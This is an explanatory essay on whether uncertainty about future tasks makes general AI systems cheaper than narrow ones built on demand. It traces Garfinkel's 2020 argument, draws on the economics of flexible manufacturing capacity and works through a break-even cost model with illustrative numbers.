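# Uncertainty about future tasks as a reason to prefer general AI systems over narrow ones built on demand

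## The argument, its premises and its origin

Suppose a furniture importer uses AI to translate its suppliers' contracts. The manager expects the firm to want AI for other tasks next year, but she does not know which. They might include answering complaints, checking customs forms for a country where the firm does not yet trade, or something nobody in the office has thought of. She can pay for one AI system that handles most office work tolerably well, or she can keep the translation system and get a separate specialised system for each new need as it appears. According to one argument, her uncertainty about future tasks is a reason to expect the single broad system to provide work of a given quality for less money and time. Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made this argument in one sentence of an online comment in July 2020.

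Here, a *task* is a kind of work that a user wants done, such as translating contracts, and it may recur many times. A *narrow system* is an AI system built or adapted for one task or a small, fixed set of tasks. A *general system* is one that users can apply to a wide range of tasks, including some its makers never planned for, without anyone rebuilding it. *Building on demand* means making a narrow system only after its task has come up.

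Generality is a matter of degree, and it depends on how finely one divides tasks. Contract translation can count as one task or as a separate task for every pair of languages. A program that plays every game on an Atari console is more general than a program that plays one of them, but narrower than a language model. Garfinkel wrote in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, an online question-and-answer thread, that if AI progress is fairly smooth, there is no clean distinction between narrow and general systems.

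How uncertain the importer's manager is also depends on how broadly tasks are defined. She can predict fairly well that next year's work will involve "reading and writing business documents", but not whether it will include "checking Vietnamese customs forms". Her uncertainty is therefore a reason to choose a system that covers roughly the range of work she is unsure about, but not to pay for one that can also drive the forklift.

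### From specialisation to GPT-3

Before Garfinkel came to the argument, he gave reasons to expect AI systems to stay specialised. He gave them in *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, a podcast interview that 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, released in 2020. Eevee🔹 (2020) quoted the passage in *Does generality pay?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Garfinkel said that developers often find it easier to make two systems, each good at one task, than a single system good at both. For example, a program for one Atari game is easier to create than a program for all of them. He also drew an analogy with larger organisms, which have more specialised cells, and more complex economies, which have more specialised workers.

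The analogy is weaker than it looks. Unlike a muscle cell, an accountant can usually learn a different job. Economies get specialised work from people who could have learned to do something else, so the benefits of specialised work are compatible with general systems doing it.

The economist Robin Hanson had used the same fact about people to reach a more sceptical conclusion. In *Is Software Generality Overrated?*, written to a futurist mailing list just after a computer had beaten the world's best chess player, Hanson (1997) noted that the winner was a fairly focused system and asked how long the drawbacks of generality might delay software with human breadth. The benefits seemed modest to him because people can learn a remarkable variety of things, yet many spend all day on one narrow job. General software would run more slowly, take longer to write, test and maintain, and require the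 daunting work of writing down human common sense for a machine. He thought that if people kept doing the most general reasoning while computers took the routine tasks, the boundary between the two might move slowly. People would then serve as the general system and would also have to choose the tools.

The next day, the writer Damien Broderick replied in *Re: Is Software Generality Overrated?* (1997) that every human needs between 7 and 35 years to absorb the tacit knowledge Hanson had in mind, whereas a machine's version can presumably be copied at low cost once somebody has compiled and debugged it. This matters to the importer because she can rent a small share of a general system and split the cost of creating it with a great many other users. She may have to pay the whole cost of a system built for her own customs forms. Hanson still favoured specific tools two decades later. AI Impacts'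 *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview from September 2019, records his view that most of the value in tools lies in the more specific ones.

In May 2020, OpenAI published *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which reported results for GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The paper opens with a complaint close to Garfinkel's later argument. The usual method at the time was *fine-tuning*, which means training an existing model further on examples of one task, and it typically took thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. Useful language tasks range from correcting grammar to critiquing a short story, and for many of them such a dataset is hard to collect. Developers also had to start again with every new task.

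GPT-3 users could instead describe the task in the prompt, and the model did it with no further training. In the setting that Brown and colleagues stressed most, the prompt typically also included 10 to 100 worked examples. A new task therefore required a page of text rather than a dataset. Nobody had to write down common sense by hand, which Hanson had found daunting, because the model picked up its skills by learning to predict text. OpenAI paid for that training once.

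Garfinkel recorded his interview about a year before its release, so his remarks on specialisation predate all this. Eevee🔹 connected the two in a post of 12 July 2020, arguing that if a suite of narrow systems and one general system can perform the same services equally well, society will more likely adopt whichever costs less to develop and use. For preliminary evidence, Eevee🔹 suggested comparing the cost of GPT-3 with the total cost of producing the leading systems on its test tasks, but did not do the calculation in the post.

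As a test of generality, the method leaves out the value of being ready for a task that is not on its list. The list contains only tasks that are already well known, and researchers had long since assembled the data and built narrow systems for most of them. Eevee🔹 did notice that GPT-3 accepts tasks for which nobody has trained a narrow system, but mentioned this as one of the merits of GPT-3's interface.

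Garfinkel commented under Eevee🔹's post less than six hours later. He wrote that the interview had not really touched on what might push towards generality, and he listed some candidates. One was uncertainty about future tasks. If someone is "pretty unsure" which tasks AI systems will have to perform, and it is also slow or costly to create new narrow systems, identify a suitable existing one, or switch to new ones, then it "may simply be more efficient to use very general AI systems".

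Garfinkel was not the only one to draw this contrast. The abstract of *The future of AI and human flexibility* sets an AI dedicated to a well-defined domain, where it excels, against a flexible AI that can quickly reprogram itself for "unanticipated new tasks". Garfinkel also lists the frictions that would make the flexible AI worth having.

### The argument in four premises

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows.

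1. The user does not know which tasks will come up.
2. Creating, selecting or switching to narrow systems is slow or costly.
3. A general system does most of the tasks that come up well enough.
4. The general system's *cost of generality*, meaning what it loses to a good narrow system on the same task in price per use, speed or quality, is smaller than the costs in premise 2.

Therefore the general system is more efficient for this user.

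Garfinkel stated only the premises about uncertainty and friction. The premises about adequate quality and the cost of generality are implicit, since he wrote of systems that can handle a wide range of tasks but did not say how well or at what price. The conclusion depends on both. A general system that handles the customs forms badly saves the importer nothing, and one that reads them perfectly but costs fifty times as much as a narrow system may be the worse choice, even if the narrow system took a month to build.

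Uncertainty about future tasks supports the argument only if there is friction, meaning that narrow systems take time or money to build. If the manager could have any narrow system within a minute and for pennies, not knowing next year's tasks would not matter. With friction but no uncertainty, she would know in January exactly which five tasks the year would bring. She would still have to pay for five narrow systems, but she could order them early and would buy none that she did not need. When she doesn't know the tasks, she must either build ahead for ones that may never come or go without a system while it is being built.

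Even a user who knows which tasks will come up may prefer a general system, if there are many tasks and each is too rare to justify a system of its own. Evidence that firms use general systems for such tasks is therefore not, by itself, evidence for Garfinkel's argument, which depends on uncertainty.

*Creation cost* is the money and time needed to build, test and maintain a narrow system. *Selection cost* is the effort of finding out which existing narrow system suits a task, and *switching cost* is the effort of moving work from one system to another. Garfinkel joined these frictions with "or", so one large friction is enough for the argument. Lowering one can also raise another. If many ready-made narrow systems were on sale, the importer would avoid most of the creation cost, but she would have to compare forty customs-form readers. Better building tools would lower the creation cost,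 but her staff would still have to learn each new system and move their files to it.

Premise 4 compares costs that are measured in different units. Creation, selection and switching costs fall mostly at the start, when a firm takes on a new system, while the cost of generality applies to every use. Which is larger in total depends on how often the task recurs, which the user may also not know. The manager could be quite sure that customs forms are coming but have no idea whether there will be ten or ten thousand.

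GPT-3's scores show how well the two implicit premises held when Garfinkel wrote. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the model scored 81.5 out of 100 with an instruction alone, 84.0 with one worked example and 85.0 with several. The best system apparently scored above 90, since Brown and colleagues say an earlier model's score of 55 was more than 35 points behind it. GPT-3 therefore trailed the best system by at least five points. On TriviaQA, a quiz it had to answer from memory, GPT-3 scored 71.2%, at least as well as any fine-tuned model that also had to answer from memory. It did poorly on some reading comprehension tests and on one test of judging whether one statement follows from another.

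Losing five points to avoid collecting a dataset of thousands of examples could be reasonable or disastrous, depending on how much a wrong answer harms the user. The gap may also be somewhat smaller in practice than in test scores. Brown and colleagues warned that a model fine-tuned on a narrow dataset can exploit accidental regularities in it, so that its test score exaggerates how well it does the underlying task. They also worried that their own model's training text from the web might have contained some of the test questions, though they found that this made little difference on most of the tests.

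### Other reasons for generality in the same exchange

Garfinkel's comment contains two further reasons to prefer general systems, and Eevee🔹's post contains a third. All three can apply even to a user who knows exactly which tasks are coming, so they need separate evidence.

Scarce data is one reason to start with a general system. A developer with a trillion Shakespearean sonnets would probably do best to train a sonnet-writing machine on those alone. Far fewer exist, so it helps to train the system on general English text first and then fine-tune it on the sonnets. Another reader of the post added a real case from machine translation, in which languages with few training examples benefit from training on other languages. But this is a point about how to *make* a system, and Garfinkel remarked that it fits a world in which developers train general systems and then deploy narrow ones. It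 might explain why the importer's customs-form reader began as a *foundation model* (a model trained once on broad data and then used or adapted for many tasks), but she would still end up with a narrow product.

Coordination is another reason to prefer general systems. Three people who cook a meal together spend some of their energy deciding who does what and tracking each other's progress. Garfinkel suggested that several AI systems sharing a job would need similar effort to coordinate, which a single more unified system might avoid. The importer would have this problem if one system translated a contract, a second pulled out the delivery dates and a third entered them in a calendar. She would have it every day even if her tasks never changed, so it is separate from the argument from uncertainty, which applies just as well to a firm that only ever runs one system at a time.

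Eevee🔹's own reason was ease of use. The post compares a line of code that asks GPT-3 in plain English to translate a sentence with one that calls a translation service, which has its own format for naming the two languages. People who can ask for everything in ordinary language don't have to learn a new interface for each service. Garfinkel replied that he had never considered this factor and that it seemed right at least for GPT-3. Ease of use overlaps with his own argument, because learning an interface is part of the switching cost, so the hours saved should be counted only once among the advantages of a general system. The need to learn new interfaces is also easier to remove than the other frictions, because a developer can put a plain-language front end on a whole collection of narrow systems, though this doesn't make those systems easier or cheaper to create.

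In Eric Drexler's picture of comprehensive AI services (CAIS), advanced AI consists of many task-focused services, including services that develop new ones. Garfinkel expected proponents of CAIS to answer the points about uncertainty and coordination by saying that AI-driven research and development might eventually get very good at quickly producing new systems as users need them, and at coordinating several at once. He was unsure whether he found this reply compelling in the long run.

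## What economics says about paying for flexibility

Economists had studied the manager's choice in factories for eighty years before Garfinkel wrote about it in software. In 1939 George Stigler compared a plant built for one level of output with a plant built to handle many. *Flexibility and Competition in U.S. Food Manufacturing Industries* (Weiss, 2001) quotes the comparison: a plant certain to produce X units a week will have lower costs at that output than one designed to be "passably efficient from X/2 to 2X units per week". Away from X, the flexible plant can have lower costs, because its cost per unit barely changes while the specialised plant's rises steeply.

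Suppose a specialised bottling plant fills 100 crates a week at $10 each, but its cost rises to $16 a crate in weeks of 50 or 200 crates. A flexible plant fills any of these amounts at $12 a crate. In a week of 100 crates, the specialised plant is $200 cheaper. If the other weeks divide evenly between 50 and 200 crates, the flexible plant is on average $500 cheaper in those. The flexible plant therefore costs less overall if more than two weeks in seven require 50 or 200 crates. Shachter and Mandelbaum (2013), in *A Measure of Decision Flexibility*, point out that choosing between such plants requires the probability of each level of output as well as the two cost curves.

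Stigler's owner knows what the plant will make and is unsure only how much. The furniture importer's manager is unsure of both.

Marschak and Nelson took a broader view of flexibility in 1962. According to *Measurement and Decomposition of Flexibility of Multi-Output Firms* (Renner, Glauben and Hockmann, 2012), they proposed judging a first move by how well it allows for the best later move, whatever happens. That favours first moves that leave many later ones open. Renner and colleagues object that the definition neglects what the later moves cost. If flexibility were just the number of open moves, a manager who buys nothing this year would have as much as possible, because she could still order any narrow system. But if each system takes three months and $50,000, that count may overstate her flexibility.

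Building on demand is therefore a kind of flexibility too. Shachter and Mandelbaum call a plan *robust* if it works tolerably under many conditions, and *adaptive* if it lets the decision-maker commit to something, see what happens and then react. For the importer, a general system is a robust plan and building on demand is an adaptive one. Uncertainty alone is not a reason to prefer either. Garfinkel's frictions are a reason to prefer the general system, because they make reacting slow or expensive.

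The value of an adaptive plan depends on what the decision-maker will learn before she has to react. In *Flexibility and Uncertainty*, Jones and Ostroy (1984) formalised this for sequences of decisions, relating the value of flexibility to how much information a person expects to receive. They had in mind people who hold cash or delay irreversible investments.

Suppose a customs-form reader costs $10,000. It would save an importer $24,000 if the firm starts trading with Vietnam, which has a 50% chance of happening, and nothing otherwise. Ordering it today has an expected gain of $2,000. If the manager can wait for definite news without losing anything, she will buy only if the trade is going ahead, and her expected gain is $7,000. If she will hear only a rumour that is right three times in four, her expected gain is $4,000. If the news is irrelevant, it is $2,000, the same as if she ordered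 today. Epstein (1980) had made the same point about the extreme case of a decision that fixes everything after it, which people are less inclined to take when they expect more information.

The manager will learn a good deal just by staying in business, because she will see whether the forms arrive. In the meantime, she has reason to avoid commitments she cannot undo. Paying someone to build a narrow system is such a commitment, but renting a general system by the month is not. The same principle would count against generality for a firm thinking of training its own general system, since the training would itself be such a commitment.

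### Buying capacity before demand appears

Fine and Freund (1990), in *Optimal Investment in Product-Flexible Manufacturing Capacity*, model a firm's choice of factory capacity in two stages. First, the firm buys capacity without knowing demand. It can buy dedicated capacity, which makes one product, or flexible capacity, which costs more but can make any of the firm's products. Once demand is known, the firm decides what to produce with the capacity it bought. The paper gives the necessary and sufficient conditions for a firm to buy flexible capacity, and shows how that decision changes with the costs of the two kinds of capacity, the distribution of demand and the level of risk.

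Suppose a firm makes two kinds of pump and earns $10 on each one it sells, before paying for capacity. Demand for each kind is equally likely to be 50 or 150, independent of demand for the other. The capacity to make one pump costs $6 if it is dedicated to one kind and $7 if it is flexible enough to make either.

- The firm is sure to sell 50 of each kind, so it buys 50 units of dedicated capacity for each. Flexible capacity would do the same job for more money.
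- A 51st dedicated unit is useful only if demand for its own kind is high. That happens half the time, so the unit is worth $5 and the firm does not pay $6 for it.
- A flexible unit is useful unless both demands are low. That makes it useful three times in four and worth $7.50, so the firm pays the $7.
- After 100 flexible units, another one is useful only if both demands are high. It is worth $2.50, and the firm stops.

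The firm's expected profit is $450 with flexible capacity, compared with $400 under the best plan without it. If the price of flexible capacity were $8, the firm would buy none. Flexible capacity raises expected profit because it stands idle less often, so the firm gains from it even though it cares only about average profit and has no fear of risk.

The best plan also combines dedicated capacity for certain demand with flexible capacity for uncertain demand. By the same reasoning, the importer might keep a narrow system for the contracts that arrive every week and still want a general one for whatever else comes in.

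How much the firm would pay for flexibility depends heavily on how the two demands are related. If one kind of pump sells badly whenever the other sells well, each flexible unit, up to the hundredth, always has something to make, and the firm would pay anything under $10 for it. If the two demands always rise and fall together, a flexible unit is idle exactly when a dedicated one is, and the firm has no reason to pay extra.

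That last conclusion holds only because both pumps earn the same. Van Mieghem showed in *Investment Strategies for Flexible Resources* (1998) that a firm can gain from flexible capacity even when the demands for its two products are perfectly positively correlated, because the decision also depends on differences in the products' margins and costs. If one pump earns $20 and the other $8, and their demands move in lockstep, the best plan without flexible capacity is 150 units for the more profitable pump and 50 for the other, with an expected profit of $1,200. The firm does better with 100 units dedicated to the more profitable pump and 50 flexible units. The flexible units make the less profitable pump in a slack year and switch to the more profitable one in a busy year, when the firm gives up sales of the other. Total capacity falls from 200 units to 150, and expected profit rises to $1,250.

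### Buying capacity in steps

A firm rarely has to buy all its capacity at once. He and Pindyck (1989), in *Investments in Flexible Production Capacity*, criticised an earlier version of Fine and Freund's model for leaving out irreversibility. In their own model, the firm can add capacity at any time but can never recover the money it spent. For example, an electric utility facing changing fuel prices might build a plant that burns coal, one that burns oil, or a more expensive one that can burn either.

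Buying a unit today uses up the chance to buy it later with better information, and He and Pindyck count that lost chance as part of the price. The firm should keep investing until

value of one more unit = purchase cost + value of the option to wait.

The customs-form reader fails this test. Its expected saving of $12,000 exceeds its $10,000 price, but ordering it today also gives up an option worth $7,000, which brings its full cost to $17,000.

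Flexible and dedicated capacity are both irreversible investments, and more uncertainty makes the firm buy less of both at the start. In He and Pindyck's numerical example, flexible capital cost 20% more than dedicated capital. The two products were substitutes, like large and small car engines when petrol prices change, so demand shifted from one to the other, which ought to favour flexible capital. At a middling level of demand and with no volatility, the firm was still worth more with dedicated capital (27.6) than with flexible capital (25.5). Dedicated capital also led, by 32.6 to 31.1, at a volatility of 0.2 (roughly, the standard deviation of the percentage change in demand over one period). Flexible capital led only at 0.4, by 46.4 to 45.2. With somewhat different prices and a volatility of 0.2, flexible capital was the better choice only if it cost no more than about 7% extra.

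Dedicated capital did so well because the firm could buy capacity for the product then in demand and add capacity for the other later if demand shifted. This is building on demand without any delay, since the model assumes new capacity is ready as soon as the firm pays for it. The advantage left to flexible capital was that it spared the firm a second purchase, which was worth the premium only when demand was very unsettled. He and Pindyck warn against concluding that flexibility is generally worth little, because the figures come from one simplified model and a limited range of parameter values. They also ignored wear and obsolescence, and note that buying early gives up little if capital goes out of date quickly.

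### How much flexibility is enough

In all these models an asset is either dedicated or fully flexible. Car makers also have choices in between, and *Principles on the Benefits of Manufacturing Process Flexibility* (Jordan and Graves, 1991) describes research on them at General Motors and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. One to three years before production starts, a car company must decide which car models each assembly plant will be able to build. Sales forecasts made that far ahead had been too high or too low by about 40% on average.

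In the simplest case, two plants can each build 100 cars, and two models each have a demand of 50, 100 or 150 with equal probability. If each plant builds only one model, expected sales are 167. If both plants can build both models, expected sales rise to 178, because a plant whose own model sells poorly can help meet excess demand for the other. Enlarging each plant by 15 cars would give about the same increase, but more capacity would stand idle.

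The company would need 100 links between plants and models to let each of its ten plants build all ten models. Jordan and Graves asked how many of those links it needs. They simulated plants with a capacity of 100 each and models with an average demand of 100 and a standard deviation of 40. They drew random demands many times, and each time assigned production to sell as many cars as possible. They began with one model per plant and added links one at a time. The first link let plant 2 build model A as well as its own model B, the next let plant 3 build B as well as C, and so on round to plant 1, which could then build J as well as A.

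The result is a *chain*, a group of models and plants in which every member is linked to every other, either directly or through other members. If A sells better than expected and G worse, the company can adjust without a plant that builds both. Plant 2 builds more of A and less of B, plant 3 makes up the missing B, and the shifts continue along the chain until they reach the plant with spare capacity.

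| Arrangement | Links | Expected sales | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model per plant | 10 | 853 | 0% |
| Five separate pairs of plants | 20 | 896 | 43% |
| One chain, open at the ends | 19 | 929 | 75% |
| One chain, closed into a loop | 20 | 950 | 96% |
| Every model in every plant | 100 | 954 | 100% |

Ten well-placed extra links therefore achieve nearly as much as ninety. Placement matters as much as number. Every plant builds two models in both the five pairs and the closed loop, but the pairs bring less than half the benefit because a plant can help only its partner. The 1995 journal version of *Principles on the Benefits of Manufacturing Process Flexibility* provides a way to measure such weaknesses. For each possible group of products, the planner calculates the probability that some of the group's demand goes unfilled while plants building other products have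 spare capacity. The highest of these probabilities identifies the worst bottleneck.

Jordan and Graves then tested the idea on sixteen car models and eight plants, using figures that were realistic in size but altered to protect company secrets. Demands for similar cars now tended to move together. Complete flexibility would have required 110 added links and raised expected sales by 9.1%. Adding six links, which joined all the plants and models into one chain, achieved 94% of that gain. Several different sets of six did about equally well. The plants did not have to become very versatile, because one that builds trucks and vans can form a chain with another that builds vans and cars.

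The simulations show that the last eighty links out of a hundred add almost nothing to sales. They don't include the cost of the links, so they do not identify the best plan. Not knowing next year's tasks gives the importer a reason to want systems that cover more than one kind of work, but not necessarily to pay for one that can do everything. A document system and a spreadsheet system that can both handle invoices might give her most of what she needs.

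She can rely on the car study only so far, because the planners already knew all sixteen models and were unsure only how many of each would be needed. A chain would not help with a seventeenth model that none of the plants had the tools to build. So the case for more breadth than a modest chain provides has to rest on tasks that nobody has listed.

Shachter and Mandelbaum tried to allow for such omissions. They suggest taking the spread of outcomes that the planner did model, stretching it by a factor *k*, and seeing which plan a cautious decision-maker prefers as *k* grows. If outcomes follow a bell curve, the value of a plan to her is

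average outcome − ½ × *k* × *r* × variance,

where *r* measures her aversion to risk. A plan with a lower average and a smaller variance must win in the end. They concede that the assumptions behind this are hard to justify, and for AI the weak point is easy to find. The method treats the plan that is steadiest on the known tasks as the safest on unknown ones. A general system might do tolerably on everything in the manager's list and still fail at the first Vietnamese customs form. The method also has nothing to offer a manager who is indifferent to risk, because for her *r* is zero.

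### From factories to software

In the two-plant case, Jordan and Graves note that flexibility has no value if each plant can already meet the highest possible demand for its own model. Finished software usually meets that condition. Once the importer has a working program for translating contracts, it can translate ten or ten thousand, and she pays only to run it. Computing power sometimes runs short, but the same chips can generally run both narrow and general systems, so that capacity is already flexible. Most of what makes flexible factories profitable therefore doesn't apply to her office. She would gain nothing from having an idle translation program take over some complaints, and her complaints program doesn't have to neglect one customer to serve a more profitable one. The pooling that makes chains work is mostly irrelevant to her too.

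The importer lacks a program that nobody has developed yet. In this respect, a general AI system is more like know-how than a machine. Sutton observes in *Flexibility, Profitability and Survival* that a firm that acquires know-how for one product may later find it valuable for others it could not have foreseen. A language model's skill at reading documents could likewise be useful for forms the importer has never seen.

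Fine and Freund's two stages still fit if "buying capacity" means developing a system. Suppose the manager can think of ten tasks, each with one chance in five of coming up, and a narrow system for any of them costs $10,000. Preparing for all ten costs $100,000, and on average she uses two of the systems. Building on demand costs $20,000 on average, plus whatever she loses while she waits. Garfinkel expected proponents of comprehensive AI services to reply, in effect, that firms will no longer have to invest before they know demand. For that reply to succeed, narrow systems would have to become cheap to create as well as quick. In He and Pindyck's model, the firm can install capacity instantly, but when demand is volatile enough it still does better with flexible capacity, because with the inflexible kind it has to buy new equipment each time demand changes direction.

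Flexibility also adds to costs at different times in factories and in AI. A factory pays extra once, when it buys a flexible machine, and in the models here that machine then makes each product as cheaply as a dedicated one. The extra cost of a general AI system recurs with every use. The number of uses can therefore decide the choice between AI systems, though it hardly affects the choice between machines, and a break-even formula can show at what number the choice changes.

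## A cost model of the choice

Suppose the importer starts trading with Vietnam and has *n* customs forms to check. A general system costs *g* per form. A narrow system costs only *c* per form, but the firm must first spend *F* to create it and *s* to select it and move the work over. The firm also loses *D* in value while it waits. If both systems do the work equally well, the total costs are

general system: *n* × *g*

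narrow system: *F* + *s* + *D* + *n* × *c*

Each form that goes to the narrow system saves *g* − *c*. Those savings repay the costs at the start once the number of forms reaches

*n*\* = (*F* + *s* + *D*) / (*g* − *c*).

This is the *break-even volume*. With fewer forms than *n*\*, the general system is cheaper. If *g* is no higher than *c*, the narrow system never repays its cost.

The main example in this section uses invented numbers. Let *F* = $5,000, *s* = $500, *D* = $2,500, *g* = 2 cents and *c* = 0.2 cents. The narrow system starts $8,000 behind and saves 1.8 cents on every form, so *n*\* is about 444,000. It catches up in about 15 months at 1,000 forms a day, but would take more than 120 years at ten a day.

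Researchers use the same formula for other choices between paying once and paying every time. *Inference-Time Distillation* (2025) applies it to recording an expensive model's demonstrations so that a cheaper model can do the later work. *Optimize Cheap, Deploy Strong* (2026) describes a case closer to that of the general system. A cheap search for a good prompt saves money once, but it may find a longer prompt that costs more with every query. The larger the initial saving, the more queries it takes for the extra cost to cancel it.

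### What the terms contain

The result depends heavily on what one counts in *F*. In *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction*, Mansuri, Mehta and colleagues (2026) compared the costs of GPT-4o, a general model, and a narrow system that reads head-scan reports and records how recent any bleeding is. The two scored about the same on 100 test reports (0.850 for GPT-4o and 0.845 for the narrow system). Each report cost 0.24 cents with GPT-4o and 0.016 cents with the narrow system. The narrow system cost about $6 to create, so it would recover that cost after about 2,700 reports, or 900 a year for three years.

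The $6 covered labelling the training reports with GPT-4o and one training run. The team trained twenty versions, and counting all of them raises the break-even volume to about 10,500 reports a year. Neither figure includes staff time. Adding $1,000 of it to the $6 would raise the break-even volume to about 450,000 reports. *TRACER* (2026) calculates that $2,800 of training for an AI agent would pay for itself in 24 days at 1,000 sessions a day, but it also leaves out integration and maintenance.

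*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) divides an AI system's cost into engineering, data, training and the computing for each use. Firms that do the same task can share all of these except the computing. If a supplier has already built a customs-form reader and 100 importers split its $5,000 cost, *F* is $50 for each of them and *D* is zero. The break-even volume falls to about 31,000, and the $500 for selecting and switching accounts for nearly all of it. But the paper takes the set of tasks as fixed and known. A supplier who must build the reader before anyone asks for it faces the manager's problem on a larger scale.

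The cost per use, *c*, may also depend on volume. *A Few Good Clauses* (2026) reports that a narrow system for extracting information from contracts costs 1.8 cents per document when it processes 24 together and 14.7 cents when it processes them one at a time. The cheapest general model in the comparison costs 14.9 cents, so the narrow system could save almost nothing per use on a task that comes up only occasionally.

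### Adding quality

The two systems rarely do equally good work. Let *q* be the value the user loses per use because the general system does worse than the narrow one. The break-even volume becomes

*n*\* = (*F* + *s* + *D*) / (*g* − *c* + *q*).

*q* can be estimated with the method in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), which starts with the dollar cost of each query and adds a price for delay, for an error and for a failure to answer. The price of an error is what the user would pay to avoid one.

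Suppose the general system makes one more mistake per hundred customs forms than the narrow one. If a mistake costs the firm ten cents to fix, *q* is a tenth of a cent and the break-even volume hardly changes. If a mistake holds up a container and costs $10, *q* is ten cents, which is five times the price of using the general system, and the break-even volume drops from 444,000 to about 68,000. If instead the general system makes one *fewer* $10 mistake per hundred forms, the narrow system never repays its cost.

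*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom, 2026) compares a local model, which users can fine-tune and run themselves, with a paid one that charges for each call. It notes that pricing the accuracy gain from fine-tuning would favour the local model wherever errors have a cost. But Brom also found that fine-tuning does not always produce a gain. In three of four further domains, the local model needed between 250 and 8,000 labelled examples to match the paid one. In the fourth, it did not match the paid model with any number of examples Brom tried.

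A firm therefore has to decide before it knows *F* or *q* exactly. *ForgeSystem* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes building specialised software when its expected benefit, over whatever would otherwise do the job, exceeds the expected cost of construction, checking, human input and maintenance for as long as the need lasts.

### Building ahead or on demand

So far the customs forms have already arrived. Now suppose that the manager thinks they will arrive with probability *p*, and that she will use a narrow system if they do. If she builds it today, she pays *F* for certain, and *s* only if the forms come. If she waits, she pays *F* + *s* + *D* with probability *p*. Running costs are the same either way. Building ahead is cheaper when

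*F* + *p* × *s* < *p* × (*F* + *s* + *D*), that is, when *p* > *F* / (*F* + *D*).

With the numbers above, she should build ahead only if the forms are more than 67% likely to arrive. If waiting costs nothing, the threshold is 100% and she has no reason to build ahead. If the forms are certain to arrive, any cost of waiting is a reason to build ahead.

The same comparison gives the price of not knowing. A manager with perfect foresight would build only the systems she was going to need, and would have each one ready in time. Without foresight, the manager expects to lose, for each possible task, the smaller of

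(1 − *p*) × *F*, from building systems for tasks that never come, and

*p* × *D*, from waiting when they do.

If a task has a 5% chance of arising, her expected loss is $4,750 if she acts now and $125 if she waits. She therefore waits, and not knowing whether the task will arise costs her $125 on average. That cost would be highest, at about $1,667, at the 67% threshold, where the two options have equal expected losses.

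The loss is zero if *p* is 0 or 1, or if either *F* or *D* is zero. If narrow systems were expensive but instant, she would order each one when she needed it. If they were slow to build but free, she would order all of them today. Uncertainty about which tasks will come therefore raises her costs only if narrow systems both cost money and take time to build.

This is narrower than Garfinkel's wording, which joined the frictions with "or". The loss does not include the money spent on selecting and switching. That money raises the break-even volume and so favours a general system, but by the same amount for a manager who knows exactly which tasks are coming. Only the delay caused by selecting and switching, which is part of *D*, increases the loss from uncertainty.

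### A thousand possible tasks

Now suppose the manager of a much larger importer can list 1,000 tasks, each with a 5% chance of arising, and that 50 of them arise. Forty-five have 10,000 uses each and the other five have a million each, for a total of 5.45 million uses. Assuming the original prices and no difference in quality, she has four plans to compare.

- She builds all 1,000 narrow systems ahead. Creating them costs $5 million, adopting the 50 she needs costs $25,000 and running them costs $10,900. The total is about $5.04 million, and 950 systems stand idle.
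- She builds on demand for all 50 tasks. At $8,000 each plus the same running costs, the total is $410,900.
- She uses a general system for everything. At two cents a use, the total is $109,000.
- She builds narrow systems for the five large tasks and uses the general system for the rest. The narrow systems cost $40,000 to obtain and $10,000 to run, and the small tasks cost $9,000. The total is $59,000.

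The general system alone is $301,900 cheaper than building on demand, but uncertainty about which tasks will arise explains less than half of that difference. If the manager had known the 50 tasks in advance and still used only narrow systems, she could have ordered them in time and avoided 50 delays at $2,500 each, saving $125,000. The other $176,900 would remain even with perfect foresight, mostly because she would still spend $5,500 on a system for each small task to save $180 in running costs.

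The length of her list matters only if she builds ahead. If it had 10,000 possible tasks and the same 50 arose, the other three plans would cost the same as they do now. How the uses are spread over the 50 tasks matters much more. If each task had the average of 109,000 uses, none would reach the break-even volume, and the general system alone would be the best plan. In the example, five of the 50 tasks account for 92% of the uses, so narrow systems for those five cut the bill by almost half.

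The fourth plan's total includes $2,500 for waiting on each large task, but a firm that already has a general system doesn't have to wait. He and colleagues propose this arrangement for software: the general version serves a new need at once, and the specialised one takes over after it has passed its checks. If each of the five narrow systems takes over after 20,000 uses, the firm pays an extra 1.8 cents for each of those uses, or $1,800 in total, instead of losing $12,500 to waiting. The plan's total falls to $48,300. Even a manager who knew every task and its volume from the start would pay $46,500.

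The general system then removes nearly all the cost of not knowing which tasks would come, even though narrow systems end up doing about 90% of the work. For such a firm, the break-even formula no longer includes *D* and counts only uses after the handover. However, the fourth plan requires the manager to recognise a large task early, and it is harder to decide while the volume is still unknown.

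### If building becomes cheap and fast

Garfinkel expected proponents of comprehensive AI services to reply, in effect, that *F* and *D* will shrink. If *F* falls to $200, *s* to $50 and *D* to $50, the break-even volume falls to about 16,700 uses. An *F* of about $200 is already realistic for some software, since He and colleagues report a median cost of $177 to have AI agents write a specialised program that runs a language model efficiently on one type of chip.

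| Plan | Slow, costly building | Fast, cheap building |
|---|---|---|
| Build all 1,000 ahead | $5,035,900 | $213,400 |
| Build on demand for all 50 | $410,900 | $25,900 |
| General system for everything | $109,000 | $109,000 |
| Narrow for the five large tasks, general for the rest | $59,000 | $20,500 |

Building on demand now costs less than a quarter as much as the general system alone. The cost of not knowing which tasks will arise falls from $125 to $2.50 per possible task. On these numbers, the reply succeeds against using a general system for all the work.

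The general system is still cheaper for the 45 small tasks, at $9,000 compared with $14,400 for separate narrow systems. Having it available alongside narrow systems therefore saves the firm $5,400, compared with $351,900 when building was slow and expensive. If the three frictions together came to less than $180 per task, the general system would save nothing, because even a task with 10,000 uses would justify its own narrow system.

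Building has to become both cheap and fast for this to happen. If *F* and *s* fell to $200 and $50 but the delay still cost $2,500, building on demand would cost $148,400, which is more than the general system costs. If the delay cost fell to $50 but *F* and *s* stayed at $5,000 and $500, the total would be $288,400. For these 50 tasks, building on demand becomes cheaper than the general system alone once the sum of *F*, *s* and the delay cost averages less than $1,962 per task.

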